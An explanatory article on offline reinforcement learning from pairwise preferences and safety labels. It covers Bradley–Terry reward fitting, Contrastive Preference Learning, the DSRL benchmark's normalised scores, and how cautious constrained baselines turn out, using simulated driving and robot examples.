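# How binary feedback shapes reward and safety in offline preference-based policy learning

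## What is offline learning from preferences and safety labels?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards for what it does. Offline learning from preferences and safety labels is a variant for situations where people can't specify those rewards and don't want the agent to practise on the real system. The agent instead learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. People watch short clips from the recordings and judge which of two clips shows the task done better, and whether the behaviour in each clip is safe. From these judgements, the agent has to learn to do the task well while keeping harm within a limit. Most of the research uses simulated robots and cars.

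*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses a simulated driving task for the part of the study in which real people gave the labels. A car should cross a junction as quickly as it can without hitting anyone.

The car's *state* at each moment consists of its own position and speed and those of the vehicles around it. An *action* is something the car does, such as braking, accelerating or changing lane. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Each step earns a *reward*, a number for how well it served the task (say, one point per metre of progress). One run from start to finish is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Many papers use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but Gong and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so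 their return is a plain sum.

### Why learn from recordings

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A self-driving car learning this way would pull out in front of a lorry, receive a very low reward, and do it less often afterwards. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) rule out this approach for real roads, where trying unknown actions is not feasible.

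Asking people for preferences has the same problem, because someone or something has to perform the behaviour before anyone can compare it. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, noticed that a recorded dataset solves both problems. The segments (short runs of consecutive states and actions) already exist, so the researcher only has to replay them and ask for a comparison. The recordings need not come from an expert, and can include random driving or driving done for another purpose.

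The drawback is that the learner can never try an action to correct its estimate of the outcome. If the policy picks an action that no recorded car took in that state, nothing in the data shows what happens next, so the estimate is a guess. Always picking the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because the learner will tend to pick actions whose outcomes it has overestimated. The mismatch between the situations in the data and those that a new policy gets itself into is usually called *distributional shift*.

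### The constrained problem

One could fold crashes into the reward, at minus 100 points each. But then somebody has to choose the 100. If the number is too small, the car trades collisions for speed, and if it is too large, the car never leaves the line. Safe reinforcement learning avoids the exchange rate by keeping a separate count. Every step has a *cost* as well as a reward, for instance 1 if the car is touching another vehicle and 0 if it is not, and the designer sets a budget κ for the total:

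$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa$$

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its return, C(τ) is its total cost, and 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories that the policy π produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost stays within the budget.

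*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) defines a trajectory as unsafe when its total cost exceeds the budget, and a policy as safe when its expected cost does not. A safe policy can therefore produce many unsafe trajectories. With a budget of 20, for example, a policy is safe if half its trajectories have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 40, because the average is exactly 20.

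Offline versions of the problem often have a second limit. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) adds the condition D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε, where π is the new policy, π_β is the policy that produced the recordings, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies spread their probability over actions. This keeps the new policy close to behaviour that the data covers.

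Most existing safe offline methods assume that every recorded step comes with its cost. Haroon and Fleming see an earlier difficulty in writing the cost function. This is fairly easy for collisions but probably harder for "cut it much too close", even though a person watching the clip may recognize it immediately.

### What one data item looks like

Gong and colleagues write an item of feedback as

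$$(\sigma^{+},\,y^{+},\,\sigma^{-},\,y^{-})$$

where σ⁺ and σ⁻ are two segments, σ⁺ being the one that the labeller preferred, and y⁺ and y⁻ are their safety labels: +1 for safe, −1 for unsafe.

A labeller might compare two clips from the junction. In clip A, the car noses out, accelerates through a narrow gap, scrapes a van's bumper and gets across in four seconds. In clip B, it lets the van pass and gets across in nine. The labeller prefers A when judging only how well the car did its task, but marks A unsafe and B safe. The item is then (A, −1, B, +1). The plus sign on σ⁺ marks only preference, so the preferred clip can be the unsafe one, as it is here. In other pairs, both clips may be safe, or neither.

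Each item therefore contains little more than three yes-or-no answers. It doesn't record how much better A was or how bad the scrape was, since a head-on collision would also get −1. It also doesn't record when things went wrong.

For the junction task, people labelled the clips for task performance and safety in separate passes, with the clips in a new order each time so that one set of judgments would not influence the other. For the larger tests, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments from a benchmark that stores the true rewards and costs, and computed the labels from those values instead of asking people. The segment with the higher total reward is preferred, and a segment is safe if its cost stays within a share of the budget proportional to its length. For a 200-step trajectory with a budget of 20, a 50-step segment is safe if its cost is at most 5.

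Whether a segment counts as safe therefore depends on the budget. In BallRun, a task in which a rolling ball has to move forward, 4,045 of the 20,000 segments counted as safe under a budget of 10, and 8,010 of the same 20,000 did under a budget of 40. Computed labels are also free of lapses of attention and disagreement between labellers, which makes them good for comparing algorithms but less informative about what would happen with human labellers.

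Haroon and Fleming instead use pairs of clips labelled by which clip is *safer*, plus 200 yes-or-no judgements about whether an entire trajectory went over budget. From here on, a pairwise preference is always about the task, and safety has its own label.

### Behaviour cloning and the reference policy

The simplest use of recordings is to copy them. *Behaviour cloning* adjusts the policy until the recorded actions become as probable as possible in the states where they occurred, by maximising

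$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

over the data. It needs no rewards and no labels. In Gong and colleagues' experiments the policy outputs one action with a fixed spread around it, and the logarithm reduces to minus the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. Cloning is then ordinary least-squares fitting, with the ordinary weakness of averages. If half the recorded drivers in some state braked and the other half accelerated just as hard, the best fit is to do neither, which nobody in the data did.

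A clone fitted to the whole dataset also copies its faults, because it learns from the scraped bumper as readily as from the clean crossing. Such a policy may drive poorly, but it is useful as a point of comparison, and in this role it is called the *reference policy*, π_ref. Gong and colleagues first clone all the segments to get π_ref, then use the preferences and safety labels to move the learned policy away from it. π_ref replaces π_β in the second limit above, since the exact policy behind the recordings is usually unknown.

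The distance at a single step is log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). If the reference policy brakes with probability 0.2 in some state and the learned policy brakes with probability 0.4, the distance is log 2, about 0.69. If the learned policy brakes with probability 0.1 instead, the distance is −0.69. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The labels raise the distance for some actions and lower it for others, and a temperature setting determines how strongly the learned policy is kept close to the reference policy.

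### The DSRL benchmark and its two scores

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from one collection, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning, or DSRL. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of the 2024 journal article, gathered over 75,000 trajectories for 38 tasks in three groups of simulated environments:

| Environments | Tasks | Trajectories | Cost budgets |
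|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (in full, Safety-Gymnasium) | 21 | 51,709 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletGym | 8 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a typical SafetyGym navigation task has a car-like robot reach an objective while avoiding hazard regions. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost above a speed limit. In BulletGym, balls, cars, drones and ants run forward or circle, and they incur cost for leaving a safe region or, in the running tasks, for going too fast. MetaDrive is closest to the junction, since a car must reach its destination without colliding with other vehicles or leaving the road. Its nine tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities.

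To build the datasets, Liu and colleagues trained many policies under different cost limits, pooled their trajectories, and removed some where many had the same reward and cost. The datasets are deliberately varied, containing both reckless trajectories with high reward and slow, careful ones. A log of ordinary commuters would probably contain mostly safe, similar trajectories.

For each task the standard procedure trains a method at three budgets with three random seeds (different random starting points for training) and runs each resulting policy 20 times, so one printed figure averages 180 test runs. These runs do take place in the simulator, since the ban on trial and error covers only the training. Two scores come out:

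$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}\qquad\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}$$

R_π and C_π are the policy's average return and cost, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest recorded returns for the task. ε, which is unrelated to the limit above, is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies the first score by 100, but their tables use a scale from 0 to 1.

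Suppose the worst recorded trajectory at the junction returned 20 points, the best returned 420, and a policy averages 180. The policy's normalised reward is (180 − 20)/(420 − 20) = 0.4. If it averages a cost of 14 against a budget of 20, its normalised cost is 14/20 = 0.7, which counts as safe because it is not above 1.

Another policy that averages only 8 points scores (8 − 20)/400 = −0.03. The negative score means that the policy did worse at the task than the worst trajectory in a dataset that deliberately includes bad driving. A normalised reward can be negative even when the return is positive, as it is here, and it does not measure safety.

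Averaging costs across budgets can hide violations. On a task in which a drone flies in circles, Gong and colleagues' method had normalised costs of 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The reported average is 0.72, so the table lists the method as safe on this task, even though it exceeded the strictest budget by about a third.

A high return does not by itself prove that a learner got much out of the preferences. When Shin and colleagues replaced every reward with zero or a constant in a range of older offline benchmarks (without safety limits), many of the resulting policies did about as well as before, or better, mainly because the recorded behaviour was already good. They also found that rewards matter more where the data vary a lot, as they do in DSRL, so this should be less of a concern here.

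### Two things called "conservative"

Papers on this subject use "conservative" for two different properties, and a good deal of confusion follows.

*Pessimism* means that the learner lowers its value estimates for actions the data do not cover. This addresses distributional shift, and it would be just as necessary in a task with no safety limit. Conservative Q-learning is a well-known example. Limiting how far the policy can depart from the recorded behaviour serves the same purpose.

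The other is *over-caution*, where the policy earns much less return than the safe behaviour in the same data shows is possible. Liu and colleagues warn against such agents, calling them "overly conservative". If recorded drivers crossed the junction safely in nine seconds, a learned policy that waits two minutes at the line for an empty road is over-cautious.

Pessimism doesn't always make a car careful. If every recorded driver raced through the junction, waiting is the unfamiliar action, so a pessimistic learner will avoid it and race too. A learner can also become over-cautious while sticking to familiar behaviour, by copying the slowest drivers in the dataset. Pessimism does sometimes cause over-caution, for instance when a learner raises its estimate of the danger of everything it has rarely seen, so anyone fixing a timid policy has to know whether pessimism is the cause.

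Over-caution is also hard to detect from a results table. A normalised reward of 0.3 is excellent if the best safe trajectory in the data scores 0.35, but poor if it scores 0.9. The plot in Gong and colleagues' trajectory-classification paper makes this comparison possible. It shows each recorded trajectory as a dot, with total cost on the horizontal axis, total reward on the vertical axis, and a vertical line at the cost budget. The dots on the safe side of the line show what rewards are attainable within the budget. The highest of these may have been a lucky run, so a policy that scores slightly below it need not be over-cautious. A policy that scores far below all the high-reward safe trajectories is earning less than it safely could.

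Cost alone isn't enough to judge a policy. A car that never moves has no collisions unless another vehicle hits it, so it satisfies every cost budget, including zero. In the junction example it would also earn no points, for a normalised reward of (0 − 20)/400 = −0.05 and a normalised cost of 0. Real results can be similar. One of the benchmark's baseline methods averaged −0.06 for reward and 0.06 for cost over the nine MetaDrive tasks. Liu and colleagues rank methods first by safety compliance and then, among the safe policies, by reward. That baseline is among the safest methods in the table but ranks last on reward.

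## What do pairwise preferences tell the learner about reward, and what do they leave out?

Preferences contain no reward values, so turning them into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose between two segments. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Here the chance that a person prefers segment σ⁺ to segment σ⁻ depends on their returns:

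$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma^+)}}{e^{R(\sigma^+)}+e^{R(\sigma^-)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(\sigma^+)-R(\sigma^-)]}}$$

The probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the gap between their returns. It is 50% when the returns are equal, 73% when they are 10 and 9, and 99.97% when they are 10 and 2.

The true returns are unknown, so the learner puts in a guess, usually a neural network r̂(s,a) summed over the steps of each segment. Training then adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising

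$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log \hat P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)$$

A pair adds 0.69 to this loss when the network assigns a 50% probability to the labeled preference, 0.31 at 73%, and almost nothing at 99.97%.

### One bit per comparison

The 10-against-9 pair and the 10-against-2 pair will usually get the same label. The size of the gap shows only in how often people disagree. If a hundred people compared 10 with 9, about 27 would pick the 9, and if they compared 10 with 2, probably nobody would pick the 2. Few datasets ask a hundred people about one pair, but a network can get roughly the same information from a hundred similar pairs.

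This only works if labellers make mistakes at the rate the model assumes. Gong and colleagues compute labels that always favour the larger total, so 10 beats 9 every time and the frequencies contain no information about the gap. Error-free labels also don't determine the scale of the fitted reward. Doubling every reward makes each correct prediction more confident, so the loss keeps falling as the scale grows. The scale doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that only maximises reward, but it affects the result when the learner has to trade reward against something else, such as staying close to the reference policy.

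Even error-free labels contain some information about the relative sizes of rewards, because segments mix different kinds of steps. Suppose people judge progress in metres and dislike lane changes. They prefer 10 metres with two lane changes to 8 metres with none, but they prefer 9 metres with none to 10 metres with two. Each lane change must then offset more than half a metre of progress but less than one metre. Enough of these comparisons can determine the rewards fairly well if the segments vary in the right ways.

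### A constant that comparisons can't detect

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish a reward function from the same function plus a constant. If the reward of every step increases by 1, two 50-step segments each gain 50, so the difference between their total rewards stays the same, and so does the Bradley–Terry probability that one is preferred to the other.

This is harmless if all trajectories have the same length, since every policy gains or loses the same amount. It isn't harmless if some of them end early. Suppose an episode at the junction ends when the car gets across, when it crashes, or after 50 steps:

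| Behaviour | Steps | Original return | With 1 added per step | With 2 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 9 | 9 | 18 | −9 |
| Waits at the line | 50 | 0 | **50** | −100 |
| Crashes | 3 | 3 | 6 | **−3** |

With the original rewards, crossing is best. If the fitted rewards are 1 too high, waiting is best, because it collects the extra point for longest. If they are 2 too low, crashing quickly is best, because it ends the penalty soonest. All three sets of rewards fit the comparisons equally well. A safety label may rule out crashing but will not rule out waiting, so a constant error in the reward can produce an over-cautious policy even when the labels are perfect.

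### Which steps earned the label?

The Bradley–Terry loss treats all steps within a segment alike. Raising the fitted reward of any one step in the preferred segment by a small amount lowers the loss by (1 − P̂) times that amount. In clip A from the junction, the acceleration through the gap gets as much credit as the second of hesitation before it.

The learner has to use other comparisons to separate the good actions from the bad. Dithering presumably also occurs in rejected segments, which lower its estimated reward again, while quick, smooth crossings occur mostly in preferred ones. The learner can't separate good actions from bad ones if it has few labels or if the same ones always occur together. Longer segments make this harder because each label covers more steps.

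Preferences can also reflect luck. Suppose a car pulls out in front of a van, the van happens to brake, and the car gets across. A person watching the clip prefers it because the crossing was quick. An ordinary reward model takes only the state and action as input, so it will assign a high reward to pulling out, even though the outcome depended on the van braking.

Hindsight preference learning addresses this by making the reward of a step also depend on what happened next. A variational autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a short code and can generate new examples from such codes) summarises the steps that follow. The reward model takes the state, the action and this summary as inputs and is trained to fit the preferences. To get a reward that depends only on the state and action for policy training, the method averages over the futures that could plausibly follow them,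 using the whole dataset rather than only the labelled part. If pulling out has a reward of +5 when the van brakes and −5 when it doesn't, and vans brake one time in five, the averaged reward is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. So the policy learns not to pull out, even if the labelled clips mostly showed vans that braked.

Unlike the preferences, the unlabelled recordings show how often each outcome occurs. They don't identify which part of the clip the labeller was reacting to, so the method corrects for luck but still has to infer the rest of the credit from comparisons.

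### The two-stage route

Once the learner has a reward model, it can attach an estimated reward to every recorded step and pass the data to any offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Shin and colleagues did this and also let the learner choose which pairs to have labelled. They trained several reward models from different random starting points and picked the pair on which the models disagreed most, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that score the first segment higher. With ten models, a 5–5 split gives 0.25 and a 9–1 split gives 0.09.

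Surprisingly few labels could be enough to learn a good policy. In two simulated mazes, policies learned from 10 to 15 comparisons scored 93.5 and 86.4 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the policy that the same algorithm learns from the true rewards. When the pairs were chosen at random, the scores were 78.2 and 71.6. The labels in these tests came from the true rewards, but Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study on the larger maze with labels from six people. The best version had a raw score of 122.6 with the human labels, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Moving a ball through a maze is an easy case, though, because the ball's position already explains most of the reward.

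In the two-stage approach, errors from the first stage carry over into the second. The algorithm searches for behaviour with high fitted reward, so it tends to find behaviour for which the reward model's predictions are too high, as well as behaviour for which its own value estimates are too high. The approach is also complex, since a typical version trains a reward model, two kinds of value function and a policy.

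### Contrastive Preference Learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) trains the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. CPL starts from a different assumption, that people prefer the segment with less *regret*. An action's regret is the return lost by taking it instead of acting optimally from the same state.

Regret and return can rank the same two clips differently. Suppose one clip begins on an open road, and the car covers 40 metres where the best driver would cover 50. Another begins behind a lorry, and the car covers 10 metres, the most any driver could have covered. The first clip has the higher return (40 against 10), but the second has the lower regret (0 against 10). Hejna and colleagues give the example of a task that gives reward only at the goal. A segment that moves towards the goal without reaching it has the same return,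 zero, as one that moves away from it, but people would hardly be indifferent between them.

Let Q\*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V\*(s) be the expected return from acting optimally from s onwards. The *optimal advantage* A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s) is the regret with its sign reversed. CPL replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with these advantages. Like the reward, the advantage is unknown, but it has a useful connection to the policy.

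To see it, let "optimal" include a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, with temperature α. At a given state, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

The solution reweights the reference policy in favour of actions with high Q\*:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

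Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting π\* back into the sum gives the value of the state, V\*(s) = α log Z(s). Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging then gives

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)$$

The advantage of an action is therefore α times the log ratio from the previous section. With this expression in place of the advantage, the unknown function disappears and only the policy is left to train:

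$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\pi)=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\left[\sum_{\sigma^+}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\;-\;\sum_{\sigma^-}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]}}$$

(This leaves out the discount factor. Hejna and colleagues mostly use a simpler version without π_ref, where a bonus for randomness replaces the penalty. Gong and colleagues use the version with π_ref inside their own method.)

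At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all the log ratios are zero and the predicted preference for each pair is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of one action in the preferred segment and halves that of one action in the rejected segment, the difference in the exponent with α = 1 is log 2 + log 2 = log 4, and the predicted preference rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.

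CPL also removes the undetectable constant, because adding the same amount to every action's advantage would make the policy's probabilities sum to something other than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy when given unlimited preferences from people who judge by regret.

With a limited dataset, many different policies can have the same loss. If a policy halves the probability of every recorded action in two segments of equal length, the summed log-probabilities of both segments fall by the same amount and the loss doesn't change. The freed probability goes to unrecorded actions, which offline learning should avoid. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a factor below 1, so that high probabilities for recorded actions lower the loss. They also tried starting from a behaviour-cloned policy, which helped on some tasks and hurt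 on others.

Credit assignment is no easier than before. The loss still sums over all steps of a segment, so it pushes every log ratio in the preferred segment equally in the same direction.

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks with segments of 64 steps. With one comparison per segment and direct access to the robot's state, CPL beat the two-stage baseline on five of the six. With camera images instead, the two performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, against 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for the baseline. Hejna and colleagues computed the labels from regret, which CPL assumes people judge by, so these tests don't show whether people do. Gong and colleagues computed their labels from total reward, so the open-road clip in the example above would win, and a loss based on regret would then reinforce its mediocre driving.

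Hejna and colleagues ran a smaller test with human preferences, 100 or 500 per dataset, on two simulated walking robots. The results were mixed. CPL outscored the two-stage baseline on one dataset (109.1 to 88.6) but scored lower on another (48.3 to 71.6). They suspect the labels for the second came from a single person following a fixed set of rules, which may not have matched the regret model. This explanation is plausible, but real labelling projects also give people rules to follow.

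### How many preferences are enough?

These experiments don't show how the number of labels needed grows with the length of the task. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies that question mathematically. It assumes that every trajectory lasts exactly H steps, each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and there is no safety limit. Labels apply to complete trajectories rather than short segments. The undetectable constant does no harm here because the length is fixed.

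The first setting is *scalar outcomes*, where each recorded trajectory comes with a noisy score that equals its return on average. The OPAC algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds a reward function and a value function that fit the scores and are consistent with each other, but make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. Then it shifts the policy towards actions that still look good under those functions. Its pessimism therefore covers uncertainty about both the reward and what happens after unfamiliar actions, whereas a two-stage method usually treats its fitted reward as correct.

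The guarantee requires three conditions. The true reward function must be among the learner's candidates. Its candidate value functions must be able to represent the policies' values and the result of looking one step ahead under any candidate reward. Finally, the data must cover what the best policy does. For each state, action and step, Ren and Xie divide how often the best policy takes that action in that state at that step by how often the recorded policy did. They measure coverage by the largest of these ratios, C. If the best policy uses a certain gap in 20% of its trajectories and the recorded drivers used it in 1%, C is at least 20.

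If these conditions hold exactly, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π\* by at most about

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where J is the average return and n is the number of trajectories, leaving out logarithmic factors. To get within ε of the best return, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² part. With a reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is H³/ε². So doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of trajectories by 16 for the same absolute error, where step-by-step rewards would have a lower bound that grows by 8.

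The proof of the H⁴ factor uses a very simple task with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. The extra factor of H comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number, not from exploration or coverage, so it quantifies the difficulty of credit assignment.

When preferences replace the scores, OPAC stays almost the same. Instead of fitting the scores by least squares, it fits the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The bound becomes

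$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha_C}}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c_C\,H\,C}{n}}\right]$$

where n now counts pairs, and α_C and c_C are constants that depend on the comparison model and the range of possible returns. The dependence on length, coverage and sample size in the leading term is unchanged. In this sense going from a score to a single bit is cheap, and most of the cost comes from not having rewards for individual steps.

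The constants are somewhat suspect, however. The Bradley–Terry probability rises only from 99.97% to 99.99% when the gap in return grows from 8 to 9, so comparisons between very unequal trajectories contain almost no information about the size of the gap. Long trajectories can have very unequal returns. Ren and Xie treat the comparison model as fixed, so the constants absorb this difficulty, and they describe comparisons as adequate when they are "sufficiently informative". The theory also doesn't cover the error-free labels in most benchmarks, because it assumes that people make mistakes at the Bradley–Terry rate.

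Learning can require far more data when the outcome isn't a sum over steps. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, with one success-or-failure label per trajectory. Almost all the recorded trajectories fail, and the label doesn't show which step went wrong. The number of trajectories needed can grow as 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. By their formula, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate on a 20-step task can take more than 260,000 trajectories. Task preferences avoid this problem as long as people judge trajectories by something like a total over the steps.

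### How much does the reward matter?

All of this assumes that a better reward leads to a better policy. Two sets of experiments from 2023 cast doubt on that for some popular benchmarks. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline agents on deliberately wrong rewards: zero at every step, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They used D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets without safety limits, in which a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. These are some results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on three simulated robots:

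| Robot and data | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as it can without falling over. On the "medium" dataset, which was recorded from a half-trained policy, the agent did better with its reward reversed than with the correct reward. It also stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

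The explanation combines pessimism with how the data were produced. An episode ends when the hopper falls, and Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data when they used wrong rewards. Falling therefore takes the agent outside the recorded behaviour, and a pessimistic agent treats anything outside it as terrible. To stay within the data, the agent stays upright, and the hoppers that stay upright in these recordings are mostly hopping forward. The reward hardly matters because there is only one good way to stay within the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

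The last two rows of the table show when this fails. The replay data come from many policies, so an agent can stay within the data and still act well or badly, and it needs a reward to choose between the two. The cheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps however badly it runs, so survival doesn't indicate quality. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On the walker's medium data, Conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with all rewards set to zero.

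Li and colleagues used the true reward to select the agents behind these good results, though not to train them. For every dataset and every wrong reward, they tried up to four settings of each algorithm and kept the one with the best true score. Someone with no reward at all couldn't have done this.

"Safe" in these tests means not falling over. Li and colleagues separately tested whether policies stay within a cost budget, using 16 SafetyGym datasets from DSRL. They kept the true rewards, deleted every step with a non-zero cost, and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within budget on 9 of the 16 datasets, but on the four circle tasks its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the budget. Because this test used the true rewards, it doesn't show that training with a zero or reversed reward keeps a policy within a cost budget.

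Shin and colleagues ran their masking tests on 17 D4RL tasks with another algorithm, advantage-weighted regression. On the hopper's medium data, the raw return was 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 when every reward was the dataset average. In the larger maze, the same change lowered the return from 134.6 to 30.5, because the recordings show a ball travelling to many places and only the reward identifies the right one. With all rewards at zero, this algorithm reduces to behaviour cloning, so the test partly measures how well a policy that copies the data performs.

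Shin and colleagues kept only 5 of the 17 tasks as suitable for testing learned rewards. Even that list is a little generous, because one of the five, a kitchen task, scored 0.3 with both true and zero rewards, and another only just reached their threshold. Scores can also be similar because the algorithm failed to learn under either reward. This evidently happened on the cheetah's expert data, where the algorithm returned 468 with true rewards and 493 with zeros, compared with 4,096 on the medium data.

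The human-preference test of CPL used some of the same robots and datasets, which allows a rough check. The first two columns show Hejna and colleagues' scores with human preferences, and the last two show Li and colleagues' scores with no reward information. IQL is the offline algorithm used in the two-stage baseline.

| Robot and data | CPL | Two-stage with IQL | IQL, zero reward | ATAC, zero reward |
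|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.2 | 99.9 | 106.2 | 96.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 109.1 | 88.6 | 52.8 | 106.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 48.3 | 71.6 | 15.5 | 67.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 16.5 | 65.7 |

The two teams used different implementations and tuning, so differences of a few points mean nothing. Still, on the walker's medium-expert data, all-zero rewards did as well as human preferences, so a high score there is no evidence that a method learned anything from people. The replay data are more informative for the two-stage baseline, since IQL's score collapses without a reward and recovers with one fitted to preferences. CPL's win on the hopper's medium-expert data looks less impressive because an agent with no reward scored 106.4 there.

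These results weaken claims that one preference method beats another, or that a method needs very few labels, when those claims rest on tests with D4RL's hopper and walker data or any dataset that consists mainly of good behaviour. They weaken the maze results of Shin and colleagues much less, where the reward clearly mattered.

Preferences should matter more on DSRL's deliberately varied datasets. One could check this directly by shuffling the preference labels, leaving the safety labels unchanged, and training again. If the return hardly drops, the preferences weren't contributing much.

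## How cautious are safe offline methods that see the true rewards and costs?

A learner that has only labels will probably lose some return, but the labels may not account for all of the loss. Methods that read the true reward and cost of every recorded step show how much return a learner can lose for other reasons. In their paper on trajectory classification, Gong and colleagues ran several such methods on all 38 DSRL tasks.

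### How the baselines handle safety

The simplest baseline, BC-Safe, discards every trajectory that went over budget and clones the rest. It ignores rewards, so it learns as much from the driver who waited two minutes at the junction as from the one who crossed in nine seconds. The filter doesn't guarantee safety, because small copying errors can carry the car into states that the safe drivers rarely visited. BC-Safe needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each trajectory stayed within budget, which makes it a useful comparison for methods that learn from labels.

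BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag turn the cost into a penalty. Both start from an offline algorithm (BCQ or BEAR) that keeps the policy near recorded actions, and both maximise

$$R-\lambda\,(C-\kappa)$$

where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, the price of one unit of cost. Training raises λ while the policy's estimated cost exceeds the budget κ and lowers it otherwise. Suppose a quick crossing returns 9 points with an expected cost of 2, and a slow one returns 5 with no cost. At λ = 1 the quick crossing wins by 7 to 5 (κ affects both equally), and at λ = 3 the slow one wins by 5 to 3.

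The weak point is the cost estimate, because the learner can't run the policy to measure its cost. If the learner wrongly estimates that the slow crossing also costs 2, then at λ = 3 that crossing is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and the best choice becomes waiting at the line, which is worth 0. If it underestimates the costs, λ falls and the car races. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lagrangian methods tend to be unstable in practice and that some end up with almost no reward.

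Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) combines the two meanings of "conservative" from earlier. It assigns a high cost to actions that the data don't cover and learns reward values only from steps whose estimated cost is acceptable. If the cost estimates are too high everywhere, hardly any steps qualify and the learner has little reward left to maximise.

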